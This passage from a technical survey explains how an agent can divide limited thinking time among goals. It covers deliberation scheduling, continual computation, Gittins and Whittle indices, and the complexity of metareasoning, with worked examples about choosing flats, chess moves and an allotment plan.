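- *Diminishing returns*: each minute adds no more than the one before, as with the flats and the chess.

When objects improve linearly without limit, the best rule is to work on the one with the steepest profile among those whose deadlines have not passed. If one object gains 5 a minute and is due in four minutes, and another gains 3 a minute and is due in six, the robot spends four minutes on the first and two on the second, for a total gain of 26. It has no reason to put off work on the steeper object, because working on an object now does not reduce what the robot can gain from it later.

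With diminishing returns it does. Suppose the landlord will ring at the end of minute 4, and the woman's chess move is due at the end of minute 6. If she always chooses the highest next gain, she spends the first four minutes on A, B, B and A and gains 31. The flats are then settled, and her last two minutes on the chess add only 2 and 1, for a total of 34.

Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. Minutes 5 and 6 are useful only for the chess, so the method assigns them first and credits them with the chess's two best gains, 8 and 7. From minute 4 back, the flats are available too. The method compares their gains of 10, 6, 3 and 1 with the chess's remaining 2 and 1, and gives three of the first four minutes to the flats and one to the chess, for a total gain of 36. Her forward choices went wrong because she took the chess's best gains while she could still have been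 thinking about the flats, and then had two minutes that she could use only for chess.

The general method divides time into small slices and gives each slice to the open goal whose next gain is highest. Dean and Boddy state that small enough slices bring the result as close as desired to the best total. Schut and Wooldridge report that Boddy and Dean (1994), in *Deliberation scheduling for problem solving in time-constrained environments*, proved a version of this method optimal for profiles made of straight segments with decreasing slopes. Boddy and Dean also extended the method to events that may happen at any time between an earliest and a latest moment, which requires allowing for the chance that an event will be over before the agent has finished thinking about it.

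The method settles how many minutes each goal gets but leaves some freedom in the order of those minutes. The woman could spend minutes 1 to 3 on the flats and minutes 4 to 6 on the chess, and change subject only once. But if something interrupted her after three minutes, she would have only 19. If she started with A, B and A instead, she would have 24 at that point and still reach 36 if nobody interrupted her. The order could also matter to Dean and Boddy's robot, because it makes a new plan whenever it predicts a new event.

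### What the method takes for granted

Dean and Boddy list eight assumptions behind their analysis:

- Predicting an event takes a fixed time, which the analysis can leave out.
- Predicted events happen when the agent expects them.
- Each type of event has its own decision procedure.
- Switching between procedures costs almost nothing.
- The total utility is the sum of the utilities of the separate responses.
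- Procedures with linear or diminishing returns are available.
- More thinking never lowers utility.
- Carrying out a response takes almost no time.

They claim, without giving an argument, that realistic problems often allow the first four to be relaxed. They show how to relax the last two in simple cases. More thinking can lower utility if the agent's observations go out of date while it thinks, so the agent also has to choose when to make them. If all that matters is the combined time for thinking and acting, the agent should stop thinking when another minute of thought would save less than a minute of action.

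The assumption about sums is much harder to give up. It implies that the responses are independent, so that the agent gains nothing by coordinating them. Goals can be compatible without being independent. The woman can rent either flat and still plant her allotment, but if she rents one that is an hour away from it, she will want vegetables that need less attention. The value of planning the beds then depends on which flat she chooses, so the numbers in row C are not fixed until she has chosen. Dean and Boddy say that the procedures become complicated when all the responses depend on one another, and they leave that case for another paper.

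Zilberstein deals with one kind of dependence, where one procedure uses another's answer. His example is a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker's gender and accent, then proposes several possible utterances, then checks which makes the best linguistic sense. Better classification makes the later steps more productive. He therefore gives each step a *conditional performance profile*, with a separate curve for each quality of input, and chooses the times for all the steps together.

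*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) describes a similar problem, in which a robot courier must deliver parcels around a simulated city as quickly as possible. The robot can think about the order of its stops or about the path from one stop to the next. These tasks are not independent, since a path planned between two stops is useless if the robot later reorders its stops so that those two are no longer consecutive.

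Boddy and Dean measured performance profiles on random grids in which each location had a 20% chance of being blocked. Without a planned path, the robot took about three times as long between stops as it would have with nothing in its way. A complete path was on average 7% longer than the direct distance, and the expected saving rose steadily until the path was complete. Reordering the stops had diminishing returns and eventually produced a tour that was on average within 2% of the shortest.

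Boddy and Dean had the robot settle the order of its stops first, so that it wouldn't plan paths it never used. The robot chose how long to spend on ordering by minimizing the expected total time for ordering, path planning and travel. It then scheduled path planning backwards from the last leg, because it could plan later legs while travelling along earlier ones. If planning a path saves very little, only the last leg is worth planning, and only while the robot is travelling between other stops. Boddy and Dean also found an optimal schedule for a limited mixture of ordering and path planning, in which the robot plans paths for the first few stops and then treats the rest as a new ordering problem. With unrestricted mixing, they would have had to consider exponentially many combinations. These schedules are optimal only relative to the measured averages and to simplifications such as treating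 every leg of an improved tour as equally long.

More recent tests show that the best way to divide time depends heavily on whether returns diminish. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) studies a planner with several half-finished plans, each of which becomes useless after some time. An agent going to the airport, for instance, must finish planning the bus journey before the bus leaves. If two plans each need five more minutes and both expire in six, the planner should give all its time to one of them.

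The planner needs only one plan to succeed, so its objective differs from the woman's. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their failure probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms. The backward method therefore still applies when the deadlines are known, with the logarithm of each plan's failure probability in place of its utility. It finds the best schedule efficiently if these logarithms, as functions of thinking time, have diminishing returns, but the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method for it is known.

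Shperberg and colleagues compared the backward method, over 500 attempts in each setting, with a greedy rule that rates each plan by its best average gain per unit of time, much like the averaging remedy for the allotment. With ten plans, known deadlines and completion times that gave diminishing returns, the backward method succeeded in 88% of attempts and the greedy rule in 60%. When completion times followed a bell curve, so that most plans needed substantial start-up time, the backward method fell to 41% and the greedy rule rose to 93%. With unknown deadlines, the greedy rule averaged 73% across all settings and the backward method 41%. These results cover only the best-performing version of each method, so both may do somewhat worse in practice, but the reversal is far too large to be explained by this selection.

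### Problems that may never arise

An agent can also think about problems before they arise. Horvitz calls this *continual computation*. Most computers are idle much of the time and occasionally overloaded, and he asks how a computer should use its idle time to prepare for what may come next. A chess player faces the same question while her opponent is thinking.

Suppose the woman's opponent will capture her bishop with probability 0.6, in which case she will need 40 minutes to work out a reply. With probability 0.3 he will castle, and she will need only 5. (The remaining 0.1 covers moves she has not thought of, for which Horvitz's model can include a single "unknown" category.) If $t_i$ is the time that problem *i* needs and $s_i$ the part of it she does in advance, her expected delay after his move is

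$$\sum_i p_i\,(t_i - s_i).$$

Each minute of preparation for a problem reduces this sum by the probability of that problem, whatever the problem's size. An agent therefore minimises the expected delay by working on the likeliest problem until it is solved, then on the next likeliest, and so on, which is Horvitz's first theorem. If she has ten minutes, she saves 6 minutes on average by spending them all on the capture, but only 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.5 if she deals with castling first because it is quick. She doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as she can rank them.

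Size doesn't matter here because unfinished work keeps its value. After the capture she can carry on from where she stopped, so ten minutes of analysis now save her ten minutes later, even though no reply is ready. The allotment would lose its disadvantage under these conditions too, since each of its three minutes would also save a minute later. Size would matter if she had to reply at once, because a half-finished analysis might then be worth nothing.

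When delay does more harm on some problems than on others, Horvitz multiplies each problem's probability by the harm of a minute's delay. If losing a minute does three times as much harm after castling as after the capture, she should prepare for castling first, since 0.3 × 3 is greater than 0.6.

Horvitz then considers anytime algorithms, whose partial answers are useful. Each problem's rate is the marginal return from preparing for it, multiplied by the probability that it will arise. If the rates are constant, the agent should finish the problem with the highest rate before starting another. If returns diminish, it should always work on the problem whose rate is currently highest, as in the flats and chess examples. The agent doesn't need to know when its idle time will end, because at every moment it has already made the largest gains available.

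Rising returns are manageable when the problems can be ordered so that the lowest rate for each is above the highest rate for the next. The agent should then solve them in that order. Otherwise, the best plan depends on how long the idle time is likely to last. Suppose the woman will have either five or seven minutes for the goals in the table, with equal probability. If she ignores the allotment, she gets 34 or 37, an average of 35.5. If she instead spends one minute each on the flats and the chess and then three on the allotment, she has 33 after five minutes and can reach 46 after seven, an average of 39.5.

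Preparation can also be worth less than the improvement it produces. Suppose that analysing a reply would add 10, 6, 3 and 1 in successive minutes, and that each minute of delay after the opponent has moved loses her 4. Without preparation, she would think for only two minutes after his move, because the third would add only 3. If she does the first minute in advance, she gains 4 rather than 10, because she would have done that analysis anyway and has only avoided the delay. The second minute also gains her 4. The third gains the full improvement of 3, because she would not have done it after his move. She would then multiply each gain by the probability of the position. Horvitz proves that in general, when delay loses value at a constant rate and returns diminish, preparation gains the value that delay would have lost up to the point where the agent would have stopped anyway, and the full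 improvement beyond that point.

By Horvitz's condition, an agent should leave its current problem to prepare for later ones when the expected gain from the additional preparation exceeds what it loses by leaving the current problem unfinished. Suppose five more minutes on the current problem would add 4, while preparing for later problems is worth 1 a minute for up to 20 minutes. If the agent will have ten idle minutes later anyway, leaving now gives it fifteen minutes to prepare. The extra five minutes add 5, which is more than the 4 it loses, so it should leave. If it will have thirty idle minutes, it can do all the useful preparation then, and leaving now adds nothing. An agent with plenty of idle time ahead therefore has little reason to leave its current problem early, however important its future problems are.

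All of these rules can make an agent change problems often, and changing takes effort. A computer has to move partial results in and out of memory, and the woman has to clear away the chessboard and find the letting agent's papers. Suppose her present goal has a constant rate of $\psi_1$, another has a higher constant rate of $\psi_2$, and switching has a one-off cost of *K* in utility. If she expects to have $\bar t$ minutes left, switching gains her $\bar t\,(\psi_2 - \psi_1)$ on average, so it pays only if

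$$\bar t > \frac{K}{\psi_2 - \psi_1}.$$

If thinking about the chess gains her 2 a minute, thinking about the flats gains 3, and switching loses her 4, she should switch to the flats only if she expects to have more than four minutes left. When the rates vary with time, Horvitz adds up the difference between them over the remaining time and compares the total with the loss from switching. Under diminishing returns, alternating between two goals soon makes their rates almost equal, so each further switch gains little. If switching loses her anything, she should therefore think about each goal for longer at a stretch, even though its marginal return falls somewhat below the other's.

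## When each goal can be scored on its own

So far the woman has had to compare her goals at every step. She could avoid most of that work if each goal had an *index*, a number computed from that goal's state alone, such that working on the goal with the highest index is optimal. Whether the flats should come before the chess would then not depend on the allotment. If each of her three goals can be in any of 100 states, planning for all three together means considering a million combinations, whereas indices need only 300 calculations.

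### The Gittins index

The best-known index comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines, or arms, to play. Brown and Smith (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, credit the solution to Gittins and Jones (1974). The solution applies to thinking if each goal is treated as an arm and each minute of thought as a play.

Let $r_t$ be the utility that a goal gains from minute $t$ of thought, counting from zero. Let $\gamma$ be the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which a gain shrinks for every minute the agent has to wait for it. A factor of 0.9 could stand for a 10% chance, after each minute, that something ends the session for good. The Gittins index of a goal in state $s$ is

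$$G(s) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of minutes before the agent leaves the goal, which may depend on the results so far. The top of the fraction is discounted reward and the bottom is discounted time, so the index is the best rate of return that the goal can offer over any stretch of thinking.

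Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and two goals. Goal A gains 6 from its first minute and 2 from its second, while goal B gains 1 and then 12. Neither gains anything after that. A's best stretch is a single minute, with a ratio of 6, because including the second minute lowers the ratio to 7.8/1.9 = 4.11. B's ratio is only 1 for one minute, but for two it is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 \times 12}{1 + 0.9} = 6.21.$$

The woman should therefore start with B, even though its next minute adds less than A's. B's index then rises to 12, so she finishes B before turning to A, for a discounted total of 18.12. Taking A's 6 first and then doing both minutes of B would give 18.08.

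A myopic agent does worse than either. It takes A's 6, then A's 2, and reaches B's 12 only in the fourth minute, for a total of 17.36. The right order depends on how likely an interruption is. With a discount factor of 0.8, B's index falls to 5.89 and A should go first.

Being able to give up on a goal partway raises its index. Suppose B's second minute will gain either 24 or nothing, with equal probability, and the first minute reveals which. The average gain is still 12, but the woman would now continue only if the gain will be 24, so the ratio becomes (1 + 0.9 × ½ × 24)/(1 + 0.9 × ½) = 8.14.

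The index also works for the allotment, which gained nothing for two minutes and 15 in the third. If the woman faces a 10% chance of interruption after each minute, the allotment's index is 12.15/2.71 = 4.48. She should think about the flats and the chess for two minutes each and then start on the allotment, because the next gains elsewhere are only 3 and 2. Her chance of finishing the allotment plan is 53% under the index, compared with 35% under the myopic rule, which leaves the allotment until last.

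### What the result depends on

The reason for using a ratio is clearest with two blocks of thinking. Suppose block A takes $a$ minutes and yields a discounted reward of $R_A$, and block B takes $b$ minutes and yields $R_B$. Doing A first is better when

$$R_A + \gamma^a R_B > R_B + \gamma^b R_A, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{R_A}{1-\gamma^a} > \frac{R_B}{1-\gamma^b}.$$

Each denominator is the discounted length of the block multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, so the block with the higher ratio of reward to time should go first. Gittins and Jones based their proof on exchanges of this kind.

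The exchange relies on four conditions. The goals must be independent, so that what the woman learns about the flats does not change $R_B$ for the chess. She must serve exactly one goal at a time. A goal must stay unchanged while it waits, or $R_B$ would change during the $a$ minutes she spends on A. Discounting must be geometric, so that a minute's delay shrinks all later gains by the same factor whenever it occurs.

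Ordinary situations often break these conditions. A known deadline doesn't fit geometric discounting, because the better choice can depend on how much time is left. With one minute left, A yields 6 and B yields 1, but with two minutes left, A yields 8 and B yields 13. If the woman knew she had exactly six minutes for the flats, the chess and the allotment, the order above would leave her one minute short of a planting plan. Horvitz's switching cost breaks the condition that a goal stays frozen while she works on others, because whether she has to set up the chessboard again depends on what she has done in the meantime.

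### Options that compete within one decision

An index sometimes works inside a single decision too. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain this in *The Gittins Index* with Pandora's box, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved. An agent holds a sure 10 and can pay 1 each to open two boxes. Box 1 contains 14 or nothing with equal probability, and box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The agent may open both boxes but keeps only one prize.

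Box 1 looks better when judged one step ahead, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for box 2. A box's index is the guaranteed prize at which opening the box would exactly break even. The index of box 1 is 12, since ½ × (14 − 12) = 1. Box 2 has a higher index of 13, since ⅕ × (18 − 13) = 1. Opening box 2 first is better, with an expected total of 11.4 against 11.3, because an agent that doesn't find the prize there can still open box 1.

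In Pandora's box the agent must open a box before taking its prize. A person choosing a flat can sign for one she has not fully examined, and then the index can fail. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options:

- The long shot is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.
- The favourite is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability.
- The fallback has a known value.

Each computation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2 and reveals exactly what either the long shot or the favourite is worth. The fallback is too poor to matter, so an agent who stops at once takes the favourite and expects 1. If she examines the long shot, she gets 1.5 half the time and otherwise takes the unexamined favourite, so she expects ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 − 0.2 = 1.05. If she examines the favourite first, she gets 1.75 half the time. Otherwise the favourite is worth only 0.25, and examining the long shot as well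 raises her expected payoff to 0.675. Overall, she expects ½ × 1.75 + ½ × 0.675 − 0.2 = 1.0125.

Now let the fallback be worth 1. Whichever option she examines first, a bad result leaves her with the fallback and makes it worth examining the other option. Starting with the long shot gives ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.175 − 0.2 = 1.1375, and starting with the favourite gives ½ × 1.75 + ½ × 1.05 − 0.2 = 1.20. Stopping at once still gives 1, so the gains from computing are:

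| Value of the fallback | Examine the long shot first | Examine the favourite first |
|---|---|---|
| Too low to matter | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.20 |

Which computation is better changes when the fallback's value passes 0.4, even though the long shot and the favourite stay the same, so no index computed from each option alone can reproduce this change. However, Hay and colleagues prove that the fallback's influence is limited, in that the fallback values at which computing is worthwhile always form one unbroken interval. In this example, the interval contains everything below 1.35.

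The reversal disappears if the agent must examine an option before choosing it. The long shot then has an index of 1.1 and the favourite 1.35, and starting with the favourite is better even when the fallback is worthless (1.0125 versus 0.95). The reversal therefore comes from the agent's freedom to take the favourite without examining it, which is valuable only when she has nothing else to fall back on.

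*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that when an agent may take an option without examining it, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. But there are simple policies that commit in advance either to examining every option before taking it or to leaving one particular option unexamined. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that the best of these always achieves at least 0.8 of the optimum.

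Unlike these options, separate goals with additive payoffs do not compete for a single choice. What she learns about her chess position does not change her fallback among the flats, so it cannot reverse the order in which she should examine them the way the fallback did here. She can therefore still plan each goal separately if each minute of thinking reduces her total payoff by the same amount.

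### Choosing how to think about a goal

However, when spending a minute on one goal means losing what her other goals could have gained, the size of that loss depends on those goals. This matters if she can think about a goal in more than one way. Suppose a quick comparison of the flats adds 10 in one minute, and a thorough one adds nothing in its first minute and 12 in its second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other goals, the thorough comparison is better, at 10.8 against 10. Now suppose the woman has another goal that gains 2 a minute for as long as the session lasts, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. The quick comparison is then better, because following it with this goal yields 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, while following the thorough one with it yields 10.8 + 0.81 × 20 = 27.

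This is a small *bandit superprocess*, in which the agent chooses both which goal to serve and what to do for it. In *Multitasking* (2015), Hadfield-Menell and Russell point out that the best step for a goal in isolation can be wrong in the superprocess. They conclude that many applications of decision analysis are technically incorrect, since the problem an analyst solves is usually part of a larger, unstated one. They also give algorithms that they describe as the first practical ones for choosing optimal actions in superprocesses. These calculate upper and lower bounds on each action's value, and discard an action when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound.

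An index still works if every goal satisfies the *Whittle condition*, named after the mathematician Peter Whittle. The condition requires that, in each state, the same way of continuing is best at every opportunity cost low enough to make continuing worthwhile. The flats example fails this condition because the woman should be thorough if the other goal gains less than about 0.89 a minute, but quick if it gains between 0.89 and 10. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) relies on the same requirement to prove an index theorem. Brown and Smith report a 1982 proof by Kevin Glazebrook that the condition is also, in a precise sense, necessary.

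The paper's own example is an oil and gas field in the North Sea with 25 possible drilling sites and about 10<sup>15</sup> states. The paper groups the sites into clusters and, in one calculation, treats the clusters as independent, which makes the problem a superprocess. In one cluster, the best site to drill first depended on the value of giving up the cluster for something else. When that value was low, the best first site was one that would lose money on average but was cheap to drill and very informative about its neighbours. When it was between $43 billion and $66 billion, the best first site was the one with the highest expected value, because a company that may soon leave a cluster has less use for information about it.

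Brown and Smith then fixed a single drilling policy within each cluster, which made an index optimal for the remaining decisions. The resulting policy was worth $17,261 million, and no policy could have achieved more than $17,294 million. The loss was at most 0.19%, and at most 0.29% under the other groupings and geological assumptions they tried. A problem can therefore fail the Whittle condition with little loss, though one oil field is weak evidence of how often this happens.

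### Outputs that add or multiply

In the bandit model, a goal yields reward only when the agent works on it. But a better chess opening still helps the woman win games after she has turned to thinking about flats. *On the Optimal Scheduling of Attention* (Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, 2021) studies tasks that keep producing output when nobody attends to them.

When total output is the sum of the tasks' outputs, an index is still optimal. Let $u(x)$ be the output of a task in state $x$ while it has the agent's attention, and $v(x)$ its output otherwise. If a period of attention moves the task from $x$ to $x'$, the agent can credit that period with

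$$w = u(x) - v(x) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bigl(v(x') - v(x)\bigr)$$

and then apply the ordinary Gittins index to these credits. The last term is the value of the lasting change. With a discount factor of 0.9, an improvement of 1 in every later period counts as 9 straight away.

Eliaz and colleagues apply this to a manager who trains workers one at a time. Skill can be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. A worker with skill $x$ produces $x$ under guidance and $x^2$ alone, and training is equally likely to leave the worker at the same level or move them to any higher one. The manager should always begin with workers at ⅓, so ranking workers by need or by current output gives the wrong order. She should train those at 0 next if she is patient enough, with a discount factor above about 0.62, and otherwise those at ⅔.

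When outputs multiply, as in a project that succeeds only if everyone on it does, the agent needs two indices, one for each class of task. A task is *augmenting* if some stretch of attention would raise its expected output by enough to outweigh discounting. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per period. If one period of attention would raise a task's expected output from 1 to 1.2, the discounted result is 1.08, so the task is augmenting. If the same improvement took two periods, the result would be about 0.97, so the task would not be augmenting. The agent should work on augmenting tasks before all others and rank the tasks within each class by that class's index. A task's class and index depend only on that task, so she can still score each task separately.

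The sum and the product are two cases of a wider family of averages, and Eliaz and colleagues leave the other cases open. They also note that nobody knew of an index for an agent who examines several attributes of one object and then chooses between it and an outside option. The woman does this when she checks a flat's rent, noise and bus journey.

### Goals that change while they wait

A goal can change while it is neglected. For example, someone else may take a flat. Problems with such goals are called *restless*, and the standard model comes from Whittle, according to *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026). In this model, each goal can be active or passive, and its state may change in either case.

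Whittle's approximation requires the agent to serve one goal at a time only on average, rather than at every moment. She can then consider each goal separately, subtracting the same fixed amount from her reward for each minute she spends on any goal. A goal's *Whittle index* is the amount at which serving it now and leaving it alone are equally good. This definition makes sense only if increasing the amount never makes her want to serve a goal she would otherwise have left alone. For frozen goals, the Whittle index and the Gittins index give the same ranking.

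The Whittle index can rank restless goals wrongly. Suppose a minute on the flats would gain 5, but each minute of waiting brings a 50% chance that both flats will be gone. A minute on the chess would gain 6 at any time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the woman should do the flats first, because that gives 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, while starting with the chess gives 6 + 0.9 × ½ × 5 = 8.25. But a minute on the flats is worthwhile only if a minute is worth no more than 5 elsewhere, and for the chess the limit is 6, so the Whittle index puts the chess first. It ignores the fact that the chess can wait, because it assumes that a minute elsewhere will be worth as much later as it is now. Her minutes actually become almost worthless once she has dealt with both goals.

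The assumption is more reasonable when there are many goals, because the agent could then always spend the next minute on another goal, and the value of doing so hardly changes. If the agent can work on a fixed share of the goals at once, and some further technical conditions hold, the loss per goal from Whittle's rule shrinks towards zero as the number of goals grows.

### Serving several goals at once

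A computer with many processors can work on several goals at once and give some goals more processors than others. Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998) study problems of this type in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. The tasks are independent and their utilities add up, but they draw on the same limited resources. The best way to handle one task therefore generally depends on the state of every other, because a resource spent on one task is unavailable to the others, now or later.

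In one example, the tasks are targets in an air campaign, each open to attack for a limited time, and the resource is a stock of weapons. The method first calculates the value of each target on its own for any given number of weapons and amount of time left. During the campaign, it uses these values to divide the remaining stock greedily, carries out only the current step of the resulting plan, and divides the stock again once the results are known. An agent could divide minutes of computing time among its goals in the same way.

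The method is approximate because each division ignores later ones. If the first weapon destroys a target, the planner can send the other weapons reserved for that target elsewhere, but its original division did not account for this. The sum of the separate values is therefore a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve. The approximation let Meuleau and colleagues handle hundreds of targets and thousands of weapons, far too many for an exact solution.

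## The difficulty and the cost of working out the best division

Like the best division of weapons among targets, the best division of thinking time can be too hard to calculate, even for an agent that knows exactly what every minute of thought would achieve.

### How hard the problem is

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) defines three problems that most agents managing their own thinking would have to solve in some form. In the one closest to the woman's, an agent has several performance profiles, a limited number of steps and a target, and must find out whether any division of the steps reaches the target in total. For example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It can save at most 2.5 in those five hours, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and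 two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a fast general method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is the knapsack problem, which asks whether you can pack items worth at least *V* in total without exceeding a total weight of *C*.

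The proof turns each item into a goal. Thinking about the goal achieves nothing for as many minutes as the item's weight, then adds 1 a minute until it has added the item's value, and then adds nothing more. The agent has *C* + *V* minutes and must gain *V*. No minute adds more than 1, so at least *V* minutes must be productive, which leaves at most *C* for start-up times. The agent therefore needs a set of goals whose start-up times total at most *C* and whose values total at least *V*, and the items matching those goals solve the knapsack problem.

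Suppose *C* is 5 and *V* is 7, so the woman has 12 minutes for these goals:

| Goal | Start-up minutes | Minutes that then add 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing insurance | 4 | 6 |
| Planning a holiday | 3 | 4 |
| Choosing a present | 2 | 3 |

If she thinks about the holiday and the present, she uses exactly 12 minutes and gains 7. If she starts with the insurance because it is worth the most, she gains 6 in 10 minutes and doesn't have enough time left to gain anything else. With three goals she has only eight combinations to compare, but with thirty she would have over a billion.

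Diminishing returns make the problem easy because the woman can use a single cutoff for all the goals. She sets a cutoff for the gain per minute and gives each goal every minute that adds more than that. As she lowers the cutoff, the total time used rises in small steps until it reaches the time she has. A goal with a threshold gets no time until the cutoff falls far enough, and then gets a whole block. In the earlier table, the total jumps from four minutes to seven when the allotment first gets time, so no cutoff gives the best division of six minutes. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that thresholds are common. Many algorithms have a set-up phase, and a route planner that can no longer improve a tour by swapping two connections at a time may start improving it again by swapping three.

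The problem is still manageable if the agent measures time in whole minutes. It can add the goals one at a time, using the previous results to find the best total for every number of minutes up to the limit. For thirty goals and an hour, this takes fewer than 60,000 additions. The number of additions grows with the square of the number of time units, so the method becomes slow only when the agent divides time very finely. Such methods are compatible with Conitzer and Sandholm's proof, which establishes only what computer scientists call weak NP-completeness.

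The other two problems concern a single decision with uncertain results. In one, a robot has five units of time to test three sites for gold, silver and copper, and can dig at only one. It should test for silver first. If the result is positive, it should test for gold next, because only gold could change its choice. Otherwise, it should test for copper next. Even deciding which option to examine first is NP-hard in general, and remains so when the agent can examine each option only once and can only find that it is worth −1, 0 or 1.

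In the third problem, the agent must identify its situation with a limited number of tests. A robot has reached a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and acting on a wrong guess would destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen, then choose the second test based on the result. This gives an expected utility of 5/12, while starting with the indoor test gives only 1/3. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is NP-hard even if each test has only one possible result in each situation. Without that restriction, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, with no limit on time.

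All three problems limit thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open what happens when, instead of a limit, each minute of thinking reduces the payoff. For compatible goals with known profiles, the difficulty disappears if every minute reduces the payoff by the same amount, because the woman can then choose how long to think about each goal separately.

An agent can also accept a good division instead of the best one. Shahaf and Horvitz (2009), in *Investigations of Continual Computation*, prove by almost the same construction that the general problem is NP-hard, and give a quick approximation. It builds one division by repeatedly adding the block of time with the highest gain per minute, and another by repeatedly adding the block with the highest gain, whatever its length. The better of the two achieves at least about 32% of the best possible total, and a slower method guarantees 63%.

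These guarantees cover the worst case, and approximations often do much better. Shahaf and Horvitz simulated an agent preparing for tasks that it could finish in time only by starting before they arrived. If a chess reply needs 12 minutes and the woman will have only 5, she has to do 7 in advance, and doing fewer achieves nothing. Choosing which tasks to prepare for is the knapsack problem. On randomly generated tasks, an approximate method came close to the optimum every time after 20 rounds. It took a fraction of a second, orders of magnitude less than the exact method.

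### Computations that serve several goals

So far each minute of thought has helped only one goal. Shahaf and Horvitz also consider tasks that share some of their work.

Suppose the woman expects one phone call on Monday. With probability 0.4, the landlord will call to ask what rent she can afford, and she will need ten minutes to add up her budget. With probability 0.3, her employer will call to ask which shifts she can work from her new address, and with probability 0.3, the allotment secretary will call to ask which evenings she can water. To answer either of the last two, she needs the bus times from the new flat, which also take ten minutes to work out.

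If she has ten minutes to prepare, she should work out the bus times, because she only has to do it once to be ready for both her employer's call and the secretary's. This saves an average of 3 minutes of delay for each call, or 6 in total, while preparing the budget saves an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she considered each call separately, she would choose the budget, because 4 is more than 3. Shahaf and Horvitz show that, to minimise the expected delay, an agent should add up the probabilities of all the tasks that need each subtask and work on the subtask with the highest sum.

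The same correction applies to utility. A computation that adds 3 to the flats and 3 to the allotment is worth more than one that adds 4 to the chess, although it would rank lower if we counted only one goal for each computation. The Gittins index does not make this correction because it assumes that work on one goal leaves the others unchanged.

Shahaf and Horvitz's rule works only if the agent can do the subtasks in any order. When some have to wait for others, finding the best set is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of searching a network of acquaintances for a group of a given size whose members all know one another. Each person becomes a piece of groundwork, and each pair of people who know each other becomes a further task that needs the groundwork for both. These further tasks save slightly more time per minute spent than the groundwork does, so the agent should choose groundwork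 that makes as many of them available as possible. The best choice is the groundwork for a group who all know one another, if such a group exists.

### Plans that expire

Shperberg and colleagues face a different complication, since each of their planner's half-finished plans expires at a time the planner may not know. For plan *i*, let $M_i(t)$ be the probability that *t* minutes of computing are enough to finish working on it, $P_i$ the probability that the finished work yields a solution, and $D_i(t)$ the probability that the deadline comes no later than time *t*. The planner learns the true deadline only when it finishes, much as a traveller may find out which bus she needs only after planning the rest of her journey. If $p_i$ is the probability that plan *i* succeeds in time, given its share of the computing, the planner maximises

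$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

This is the probability that at least one plan succeeds, rather than a sum over goals like the woman's.

The best policy may depend on how earlier computation turns out. In one example, the best fixed schedule spends up to two minutes on plan 1 and then two on plan 2, and succeeds with probability 0.75. But work on plan 1 has a 10% chance of finishing after one minute. If it finishes early without a solution, the planner has time for a third plan that is slower than plan 2 but more likely to succeed. Switching to the third plan in that case raises the overall probability of success to 0.755. Shperberg and colleagues leave open whether fixed schedules always come this close to the best policy. If the planner knows the deadlines, no policy can do better than the best fixed schedule.

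The greedy scheme does not plan a whole schedule. It chooses which plan to work on for a short time and then chooses again. Let $f_i(t)$ be the probability that plan *i* would succeed in time if the planner worked only on it for the next *t* minutes. The scheme gives each plan the score

$$Q(i) = \frac{\alpha}{E[D_i]} - \frac{\log(1 - f_i(e_i))}{e_i},$$

where $E[D_i]$ is the expected deadline and $e_i$ is the length of time that makes the second part of the score highest. A larger α favours plans with early deadlines. The scheme did best with α set to 0, so that deadlines mattered only through their effect on $f_i$.

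Shperberg and colleagues could calculate the optimum only for two plans, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of plans. In these cases the greedy scheme's success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below the optimum's. In one setting with unknown deadlines, the exact solution took 147 seconds to compute and the greedy scheme took 0.07 seconds. If the bus leaves in two minutes, the planner doesn't have time to compute the exact solution.

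### How much time to spend on metareasoning

Metareasoning can take too long to be worthwhile even when it counts as efficient in complexity theory. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers an agent that must repeatedly decide whether to keep planning or act. If the planner is efficient in this sense, so is the calculation of the best moment to stop, but that calculation takes appreciably more work than the planning itself. The agent then also has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning.

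Horvitz and Breese (1990) model this division in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. They write $t_e$ for the time spent solving the problem, $t_m$ for the time spent beforehand deciding how to solve it, and $t_{mm}$ for the time spent working out $t_e$ and $t_m$.

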